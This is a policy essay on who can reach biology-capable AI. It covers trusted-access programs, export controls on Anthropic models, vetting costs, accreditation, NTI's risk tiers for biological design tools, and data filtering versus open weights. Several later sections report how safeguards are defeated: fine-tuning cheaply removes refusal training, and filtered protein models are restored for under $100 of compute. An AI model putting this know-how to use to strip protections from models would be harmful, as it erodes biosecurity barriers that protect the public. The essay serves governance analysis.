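Anthropic's limits are harder to follow. The US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 soon after their launch on 9 June. ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules* describes a ban that lasted weeks and was tied to cybersecurity concerns. The journalist Turner reported that Anthropic prepared to bring Fable back worldwide when the government lifted the ban, and HLTH's *Anthropic Launches Claude Science and Restores Access to Claude Fable 5* (2026)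 covered the restoration on 3 July. Mythos 5 came back only for approved US organisations. A biologist in Brazil could therefore lose Fable's help with programming and statistics for reasons unrelated to biology, and still have no access to Mythos after the ban ended.

Anthropic also limited Mythos 5.1 to US organisations when it released the model in September. It now offers Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations without mentioning a country. The limit may have ended, or Anthropic may have left it off the page. A foreign scientist would have to ask or apply to find out.

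Anthropic excludes legal residents of China, Russia, Iran, Sudan, Myanmar and several other places from its research credits. The rule is based on residence, so a Sudanese malaria researcher living in London can apply, unless another law bars him, but a colleague living in Khartoum cannot. US sanctions probably explain part of the list, but the United States has no general ban on doing business with China, so part of it seems to be Anthropic's own choice.

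### Limits by institution

In 2025, OpenAI accepted only institutions that already had a service agreement. Organisations without one can now apply for wider use of the general models, because OpenAI applies its standard agreement to new customers. Most applicants for GPT-Rosalind still need an Enterprise or Business agreement.

The conditions on staff and security are probably harder to meet, because much of their cost doesn't depend on the number of users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a named insider-risk lead, regular access reviews and the "enterprise-grade security" that OpenAI expects for GPT-Rosalind cost $30,000 a year. A university with 300 users would pay $100 per user, while an independent group of seven would pay almost $4,300 per user.

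Large universities can handle the security requirements centrally. The IT department at Washington University in St. Louis announced a dedicated GPT-Rosalind workspace for the university's researchers, with sign-in instructions and guidance on responsible use. A virologist there may never have to deal with the requirements herself. But OpenAI warns that an approval does not cover every department or laboratory just because people there have university email addresses.

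A university in a poorer country may have experienced virologists but no central log-in system or security staff. Its scientists could be denied access even if they are as trustworthy as those at a richer university. Weak security does make accounts easier to steal, but a developer could address that risk by helping the university protect its accounts.

Independent researchers have no institution whose mission could match their research, and a person working alone cannot divide duties among several people. Community laboratories, where members of the public share equipment, have changing memberships and often depend on volunteers. They could name an insider-risk lead, but that person might have little authority over the members.

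Anthropic's position on individuals is unclear. In September it wrote that Mythos 5.1 was for "vetted individuals and organizations", yet the biology beta reportedly excluded individual plans. On its current page, Anthropic refers to vetted organisations but also invites "life sciences researchers" to apply.

| Route | Who can apply | Who is left out or unsure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind for organisations | Organisations with an Enterprise or Business agreement | Individuals, and organisations without such an agreement |
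| Rosalind Academic Plan | Laboratories at US universities | University laboratories in other countries |
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations, including new customers | Individuals without an organisation |
| Rosalind Biodefense | Qualified teams worldwide, including small companies | Teams whose work is not defensive |
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Vetted organisations | Unclear for individuals and for organisations outside the US |

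OpenAI has created a lower access tier, Rosalind Discovery, that might suit some smaller applicants. It covers literature reviews, data analysis, scientific programming and experiment planning, with stricter monitoring than the higher tier, Rosalind Research. Only a limited set of organisations in the Research tier can use the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research. Accepting closer monitoring in return for easier entry would make sense for a small laboratory, since the developer would do some of the monitoring that the laboratory cannot afford. But OpenAI does not state that Discovery applicants need fewer internal controls, so the lower tier may offer less without being easier to enter.

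### Evidence of the effects

Neither company breaks down its approved organisations by country on its program pages, so outsiders cannot tell whether scientists in Africa, Asia and Latin America are using these programs. A list of approvals alone would not show why a region had few users. If a developer approved 90 of 100 applicants from the United States and nine of ten from Africa, both approval rates would be 90%, and the problem would be that so few scientists in Africa had applied. The developer would have to publish applications as well as approvals, and someone would have to ask the scientists who never applied why they had not.

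Participants at the Nairobi workshop asked for decisions that reflect local context, which shows that the issue matters to some of the people affected, but we can't tell from this how many have tried to get access and failed.

Exclusion could do the most harm during an outbreak, because the patients, the first samples and much of the urgent work are in the affected country. OpenAI gave CEPI access to GPT-Rosalind in May 2026 and listed the Ebola outbreak at the time among the threats that CEPI wants faster vaccines for. CEPI is based in Oslo and works largely by funding other organisations. OpenAI's Research and Discovery approvals cover internal work by authorised personnel, and customers may not share credentials. If the same terms apply to CEPI, a field laboratory that sequences the virus would need its own approval. Without it, the laboratory's scientists could not use the model, although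 vaccine designers abroad could use it on their data.

Approval also takes time that an outbreak may not allow. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, a proposal by Bloomfield and colleagues for tiered access to biological data, describes a similar problem, in which the pressure to share data quickly and widely during an outbreak conflicts with controls on who may see it. For AI models, part of the solution would be to approve public-health laboratories in advance, so that a developer could switch on their access within hours. This would work best in regions with frequent outbreaks, where it is fairly easy to predict which laboratories will need the model.

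### The case for unequal access

A content filter that blocks dual-use biology treats a famous professor and a student in Dhaka equally, because it refuses both. If a filter blocks the research questions of 100,000 biologists and a vetting program then admits 10,000 of them, those 10,000 are better off and the other 90,000 have the same access as before. Closing the program would make access equal again without helping any of the biologists.

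The 90,000 would also keep considerable access to AI tools. Fable passes their research questions to an Opus model, and Opus models are improving too. HLTH reports that Claude Science, Anthropic's software for analysing data and preparing manuscripts, does not require special model access. OpenAI also offers Rosalind Workbench, which has guided workflows for sequencing data, to people who do not have GPT-Rosalind.

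The argument assumes that the filter would be just as strict without the program. But a developer might feel more pressure to narrow its filter if it blocked the best-known vaccine laboratories, and less once those laboratories had their own access. There is little sign so far of pressure easing in this way at Anthropic, which reduced Fable's biology blocks again in version 5.2, after enrolling the first scientists in its program. The risk could grow as programs admit more of the scientists whose complaints a company is likely to notice.

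Excluded scientists can also fall behind even if they keep all the access they had, because they compete with approved groups for grants, publications and patents. An approved group that can finish a study in half the time may publish first, even though the excluded group works as fast as before.

Which group finishes first matters less to patients, because a vaccine protects anyone who can get it, even if their country's scientists had no part in making it. But the choice of scientists also affects which diseases get attention. A program that admits mainly laboratories in rich countries will probably speed up work on the diseases they already study, and may do very little for research on neglected parasites. The case for unequal access is therefore strongest when the approved groups work on problems that the excluded groups share.

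### Discounts and sponsored access

Price is the easiest barrier for a developer to remove. Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026) offers the head of a laboratory at an accredited university or nonprofit research institute up to 25 discounted seats for a year. Standard seats are free instead of $20 a month, and premium seats cost $15 a month instead of $100. A group of seven with standard seats would save $1,680 over the year.

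The offer is open to scientists wherever Anthropic makes the plan available, but even free seats require a valid payment method. For-profit companies are not eligible, so a two-person biotechnology startup pays the normal price. After twelve months, laboratories pay whatever the plan then costs. A group in a poor country could build its analyses around Claude during the free year and then be unable to afford it.

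Anthropic kept biologists and chemists on Opus-class models, so the discount is worth less to a virologist than to a physicist, who can use the whole product.

The verification process for the discount may prove more useful than the discount itself. Applicants confirm their institutional affiliation and briefly describe their research, and Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* gives a review time of five to seven business days for most applications. Anthropic could then let verified laboratories apply for biology access by answering further questions about their project and its security. This would give laboratories without an enterprise contract a clear place to start.

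OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* describes an offer of free general access, for up to 12 months, to a faculty member or postdoctoral researcher and up to two collaborators. The offer does not include GPT-Rosalind. The applicant must work in a supported country and have published relevant research in the past three years. When it announced the program, OpenAI limited it to selected degree-granting institutions with a high level of research activity. These conditions favour scientists who already have the time and money to publish.

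OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* offers more, because successful applicants get free use of a specialised model, GPT-Rosalind, through the API, the interface that connects it to their own software. The program invites academic, nonprofit and government-affiliated teams as well as small and midsized companies, so a new company excluded from Anthropic's discount could qualify. But applicants must answer questions about security, access controls and organisational readiness, and they need someone who can build software around the model. The program covers only defensive and public-health work, so a cancer biologist would need another route.

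The first partners do not show that sponsorship reaches poorer countries. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* adds SecureDNA, which screens DNA orders, to the partners already mentioned. None of the partners named at launch is based in a country where Ebola outbreaks usually occur. A company can reasonably begin with organisations it knows, but if the partner list looked the same in the program's second year, worldwide eligibility would mean little in practice.

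### Accreditation and appeals

Even when a sponsor pays for the model, the laboratory has to pay for its own controls, but a regional body could spread that cost across many laboratories. For example, a public-health agency such as the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention could inspect 40 groups of seven scientists and supply a shared log-in system and insider-risk staff. If this cost the same invented $30,000 a year in total, each user's share would fall from almost $4,300 to about $107. Inspecting 40 laboratories would cost more than overseeing one, but even at ten times the price, each user's share would be about a quarter of what it would be if a single group paid alone.

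A regional accreditor would also know which institutes are active and who runs them, which a reviewer in San Francisco would not. But it might approve laboratories too easily, perhaps under political pressure, and a government with a secret weapons program could use its own accreditor to vouch for a front institute. Developers would have to inspect some accredited laboratories themselves and stop accepting an accreditor that repeatedly vouched for bad ones, much as Feldman and colleagues propose for research institutions. No accreditor could help a laboratory in a country that US export rules barred the developer from serving.

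Accreditation would save more work if several developers accepted it. Even within OpenAI, approval for a ChatGPT workspace does not cover the API, and approval for Discovery does not cover Research. A portable credential could record a scientist's verified identity and training, so she would not have to prove them again when she applied to another developer or changed jobs. Scientists on short contracts would benefit most. But one wrongly issued credential could help its holder get into several services. It would be safer to limit the credential to facts that rarely change, and to have each developer confirm the holder's current employer and approve the project separately.

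A rejected applicant has few options. OpenAI tells people with questions about a GPT-Rosalind decision to follow the instructions in the notice or contact support, and its help page doesn't mention an appeal. OpenAI also doesn't give detailed feedback on unsuccessful Biodefense proposals because it receives so many. Teams may revise and resubmit their proposals. Anthropic's decisions on research credits are final. By contrast, the US program for dangerous pathogens lets people appeal.

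An appeal is of little use to a scientist who does not know why the developer refused her access. The developer could give a broad reason, such as an unverified affiliation, weak account security or an unclear project, without revealing details that would help a dishonest applicant. A small laboratory refused for weak security could then fix its log-in system. Someone other than the first reviewer should decide the appeal, and the developer should publish how often appeals succeed. If most successful appeals came from one region, that would suggest the first reviewers were misjudging its institutions.

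### Private companies as gatekeepers

Even with a better appeal process, the company would still be in charge. Critics can fairly object that no public body has given Anthropic or OpenAI the authority to decide who may do frontier biology. The objection is most serious when the company has a stake in the decision. Anthropic plans to run its own early-stage drug programs, and Business Standard reports that it has added Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to its board. An applicant for Mythos could be a future competitor of Anthropic or Novartis. There is no evidence that Anthropic has refused anyone for this reason, but it does not publish its refusals, so outsiders could not tell if it had.

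The companies defend their limits mainly by pointing to the danger. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, told Reuters that the company tries to speed up drug development while being "thoughtful and careful" about deploying its models. OpenAI described its 2025 program as a conservative approach that prioritises safety in dual-use cases. These are good reasons for having limits, but they do not explain why the companies should set them.

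A stronger reply is that a developer cannot avoid deciding who gets dangerous help, since releasing an unfiltered model to everyone is also a decision. The developer also controls only its own model. A scientist it rejects can still run experiments, read the literature and use other AI systems. This reply will weaken if biologists come to need the restricted models as much as they need sequencing machines.

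Governments would not necessarily decide more fairly than companies. The US government imposed the export controls of June 2026, and a national regulator has little reason to consider the needs of applicants abroad. It seems more promising for public bodies to set the criteria and hear appeals while companies carry out the checks. The national standard that SecureBio wants would be a step toward this, although foreign scientists would need an international version. In the meantime, Anthropic could ask an outside panel to decide applications from companies that might compete with its drug programs.

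## Can access be restricted for open models and biological design tools?

When a scientist uses Claude or ChatGPT, the model runs on computers that the developer controls. A classifier checks her question, and the developer can log it, see which account sent it and suspend that account. Content filters and trusted access both depend on this control. If she downloads an open-weight model instead, she can run it on her own machine without a classifier, and nobody else keeps a log.

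Before releasing an open-weight model, developers can still train it to refuse dangerous requests. But anyone who has the weights can train the model further (fine-tuning). O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, report that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, have consistently undone these protections. A licence can prohibit misuse, but the developer would rarely find out about a breach and could not take the model back. Carter and Butchello point out that some version of a fully released model will probably always be available.

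A developer can vet people before letting them download a model. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a hosted version of AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, but offers the weights only to people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation. That check doesn't cover anyone who later gets a copy from an approved user. As an invented example, if 1,000 approved groups each had a 0.1% chance of leaking their copy in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 63%, by the formula used earlier for stolen accounts. The developer couldn't shut off a leaked copy the way it could close a stolen account.

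### How long a restriction lasts

Restricting access to a closed model works only until an open-weight model can do the same things. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measured this on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months.

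Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for biology, and the lag varies by field. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026, and about seven months for a test of reasoning about furniture assembly photographs. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the real gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show, which would turn four months into nearly eight. Four to eight months is therefore a reasonable but rough guess for biology.

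If Mythos 5.2 was at the closed frontier in November 2026, open-weight models would match its general ability in about March 2027 if they lag by four months, or July 2027 if they lag by eight. Both dates fall before October 2027, when the new US rules on DNA screening take full effect. Vetted access can delay the spread of a capability by some months, but the delay is most useful if governments and suppliers use it to strengthen the later barriers.

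Restrictions on closed models may not delay novices for much longer. Anthropic treats Opus 5, which it was already offering in August 2026, as having CB-1 capability. If open-weight models lag by four months, they would match its general ability by about December. They might still be weaker in biology, particularly if their developers left dangerous material out of the training data. If they were just as capable in biology, a novice whom Claude refused could use one of them instead.

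The lag could be longer for capabilities that the public can't use. If the copying campaigns Anthropic reported explain part of open-weight models' progress, withholding a capability should slow its spread, though nobody has measured by how much.

### Safeguards on biological design tools

Open versions of many biological design tools do not lag behind the leading versions, because the leading versions are open. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) note in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that developers typically release such models with open weights. The models are also smaller than frontier language models, which makes them easier for others to train, modify and share.

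Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found documented safeguards for only 3.2% of the models in its database. The share was 95% for frontier language models but 1.4% for biological models that are not language models. Only 2.5% of all the models had a documented risk assessment.

Many of these tools have no obvious harmful use, and some developers may have taken precautions without documenting them, so the percentages don't show how many of the tools are dangerous. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model*, another LessWrong post, adds that a catalogue of models can record their size and safeguards but not necessarily what they enable someone to do. It would be more useful to know how many of the most capable tools have safeguards, but that requires testing what the tools can do.

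Someone who gets a harmful design from an open tool still has to obtain the DNA, so supplier screening remains a later barrier. NTI has developed a metadata standard to help suppliers understand what an AI-generated sequence is for. But if the tool is open, a user can remove the part that attaches the metadata.

### NTI's tiers, and one tool taken through them

Carter and Butchello propose that developers match access to the risk of each tool. A developer first considers how the tool could help someone create or alter a dangerous agent. The rating may be higher if the developer trained or validated the tool with new experimental data, if the tool produces designs unlike anything in nature, or if it works across many kinds of organism. At every level above the lowest, the requirements are one step lighter for a tool offered through a hosted service than for one that users download.

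| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model of many proteins or genomes, with no laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that evade existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
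| 4, high | Trained on high-risk pathogen genomes and validated with new experimental data | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Legitimate users with a reason |

A user counts as identifiable and legitimate after passing an automated check of an email address or phone number and showing an affiliation with a relevant institution or group. Users who must give a reason for access also need stronger proof of identity, such as a video call or a government document. They show that they belong to the scientific community through publications, conferences or an employer with a relevant mission, and complete training on misuse if a course exists. For a specific project, the reviewer checks funding documents and institutional support, and contacts a colleague who knows the plans. Carter and Butchello note that DNA suppliers go further with high-risk orders and often ask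 for a biosafety officer's signed approval.

The level 3 example is a model of adeno-associated virus, which is used to carry gene therapies. A treatment can fail if the patient's immune system already recognises the virus, so variants that escape recognition would be medically valuable. Immune evasion would also be dangerous in a harmful virus, but this model is unlikely to work for other viruses, so it is not in the highest level.

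Suppose a biologist at a six-person gene-therapy company wants to use the tool. For the hosted version, a company email address and website might be enough. The host could then watch the number and pattern of her requests and ask about any sharp change. If she wanted to adapt the model on the company's own computers, she would need the weights. The developer would check her identity in a call, ask why she needed them and have her sign a licence that forbade sharing. After the download, the developer could no longer see what she did. If the developer later retrained the model on new experiments with many dangerous viruses, it should move the tool to level 4, and she would have to document a specific project before downloading the new version.

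The framework's best feature is that scientists can often avoid the stricter checks by accepting hosted access, which also leaves the developer with some oversight. Its weakest point is the risk rating. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that there is no established method for assigning risk levels and that many developers lack access to biosecurity experts. Developers also have an interest in low ratings, which mean less work and easier publication. An outside reviewer could correct for this, at least for tools that might belong in level 3 or 4.

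The framework's two central principles are fair access and matching access to risk. A hosted service can make access fairer because users do not need powerful computers or the expertise to install a model. The experts whom Carter and Butchello consulted also wanted flexible criteria, free or cheap access, and a person instead of an automated check to judge unusual applications. All this costs money, and academic laboratories with high staff turnover may struggle to maintain even a simple registration system.

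Carter and Butchello therefore want funders to support shared platforms that host many tools. A platform run by the US government might deter foreign scientists, and some researchers might fear that identifying themselves would expose them to funding cuts or intimidation. Feldman and colleagues propose that institutions vouch for scientists, which would relieve small developers of much of the work but make access harder for scientists without an institution.

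### Leaving dangerous biology out of training

A developer that intends to release a model's weights can try to prevent the model from learning dangerous biology. The makers of Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on genomes, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, from its training data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model performed poorly as a result on tasks involving viruses that infect humans.

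Later tests show that the exclusion was only partly durable. Some of the same researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on human viruses and found that it became better at predicting human viruses it had not seen. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, worked with academic and non-profit partners and found that common techniques could recover harmful knowledge. They concluded that this knowledge may persist inside the model despite the exclusion.

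O'Brien and colleagues tested the same idea on language models. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text from which they had removed material related to biological threats. More than 90% of documents passed a keyword check. The strictest version of the filter removed every document the check flagged, while a milder version used a classifier to keep the harmless ones in the final stage of training. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

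The filtered models scored much worse on questions used as a proxy for dangerous biology knowledge, and near chance in one format, without losing unrelated abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models protected by other methods.

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing. Earlier protections were so weak that a tenfold improvement in resistance still left the filter cheap to reverse. The estimate assumes that the person has suitable data and knows how to train a model. Those requirements would stop many novices but not a skilled group.

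The filtered models could also use dangerous information when the researchers included it in the prompt. Filtering therefore offers less protection if the model can search the web, although a person who can find the right document online may gain little from the model. O'Brien and colleagues see a possible advantage for hosted models. A developer could leave dual-use biology out of the model, then connect a restricted library of it for trusted users, such as vetted virologists. Anyone else who got past the content filter could extract much less.

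Maiwald and colleagues ran the most systematic test on biological models, training protein models of five sizes with and without viral proteins in the data. The models trained without viral proteins were worse at tasks involving those proteins but hardly differed on other tasks. The effect grew with model size. From the smallest size to the largest, those models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins.

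Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance and cost less than $80 in computing, even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it could become a real obstacle for much larger models. The study measured accuracy on viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm, and one family, the retroviruses, accounted for most of the lost performance. Even so, the results are a good reason not to rely on filtering alone to safeguard an open biological tool.

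### Controlling the data

Fine-tuning can restore an ability only if the person has suitable data. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), a policy article in *Science*, proposes controls on the most hazardous data used to train biological models. The proposal is based on the view that these models will probably continue to depend on learning patterns from large datasets, a view shared by the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025).

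In a companion paper on the same scheme, Bloomfield and colleagues sort data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. The vast majority of biological data belongs at level 0 and stays unrestricted. Level 1 covers basic sequences and structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes, and level 2 covers data on traits such as host range in viruses that could cause animal pandemics. Level 3 covers data that would help a model learn what makes viruses that infect humans more transmissible, more harmful or harder to treat. Level 4 covers data on variants that exceed known natural strains in these traits.

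Approved scientists would work with the most sensitive data inside a trusted research environment, a secure computing system like those already used in health research. They would send their code to the data, and only outputs that had passed a risk check could leave. A scientist could train a model there, but could not take away the raw weights if the model was trained on high-hazard data. Vetting would therefore apply to the people who build a model instead of its users. Developers could then release other models more freely, because people without approval would lack the data to add the most dangerous abilities.

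The controls would apply only to newly created data. Bloomfield and colleagues also want to lift them for pathogens causing a major outbreak, when fast sharing can save lives. Limiting the controls to new data is realistic, but it leaves data already in public archives available for fine-tuning. Maiwald and colleagues say most of the relevant data for protein models is public, so the proposal would do more to slow future capabilities than to contain present ones.

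The case for data controls also assumes that models need experimental data about what a virus does, not only its genetic sequence. That is uncertain, because some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. Maiwald and colleagues offer some support for controls, since their models did not readily transfer what they learned from some viral families to others. Withholding data on a family could therefore keep a model weak on it.

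*Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*, a podcast with Pannu and Bloomfield, discusses enforcement through conditions on US National Institutes of Health grants and through a mandatory federal regime. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) proposes a single tiered system for access to federal biological data, partly to make American research more competitive. Such a system could also help enforce biosecurity levels, but neither route would bind a foreign laboratory without American funding.

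### The case for openness

Lu and Lewis (2025), in *Governance strategies for biological AI*, object that policy focused on dual-use risk is merely reactive. They want governments to also actively promote the benefits of biological AI, including by investing in public priorities. Many of these benefits have come through open tools, so restricting access can deprive patients of some benefits even if it also prevents harm.

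Scientists need to be able to repeat one another's work, so many journals and funders require authors to share their data and tools. A company can change or withdraw a hosted model, but a downloaded copy stays the same, so another laboratory can rerun an analysis years later. Of the two main studies of filtering, O'Brien and colleagues released their models for others to examine, while Maiwald and colleagues withheld theirs because of the potential for misuse. Anyone who wants to check the Maiwald results in full must pay to train the models again.

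Open models can also save money, especially for a laboratory that already owns suitable computers and runs the same analysis thousands of times. A laboratory without the hardware or the expertise may do better with a subsidised hosted service. Running a model locally also lets the virology group described earlier keep its unpublished sequences within the university.

Perhaps the strongest argument for open weights is independence. Export controls can interrupt access to a hosted model, as they did with Fable 5, but no company or government can switch off a model that a scientist has already downloaded. O'Brien and colleagues also list the wider distribution of power among the benefits of open weights. These benefits are greatest for scientists who get the least from trusted access programs.

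For tools at NTI's two lower levels, these advantages seem to outweigh the small risk. At level 4, one release could give everyone a dangerous capability permanently. A developer unsure about a tool can host it first and publish the weights later if experts find little to worry about. For this to work, journals would have to accept papers about hosted tools, perhaps by letting reviewers examine the weights on a secure computer.
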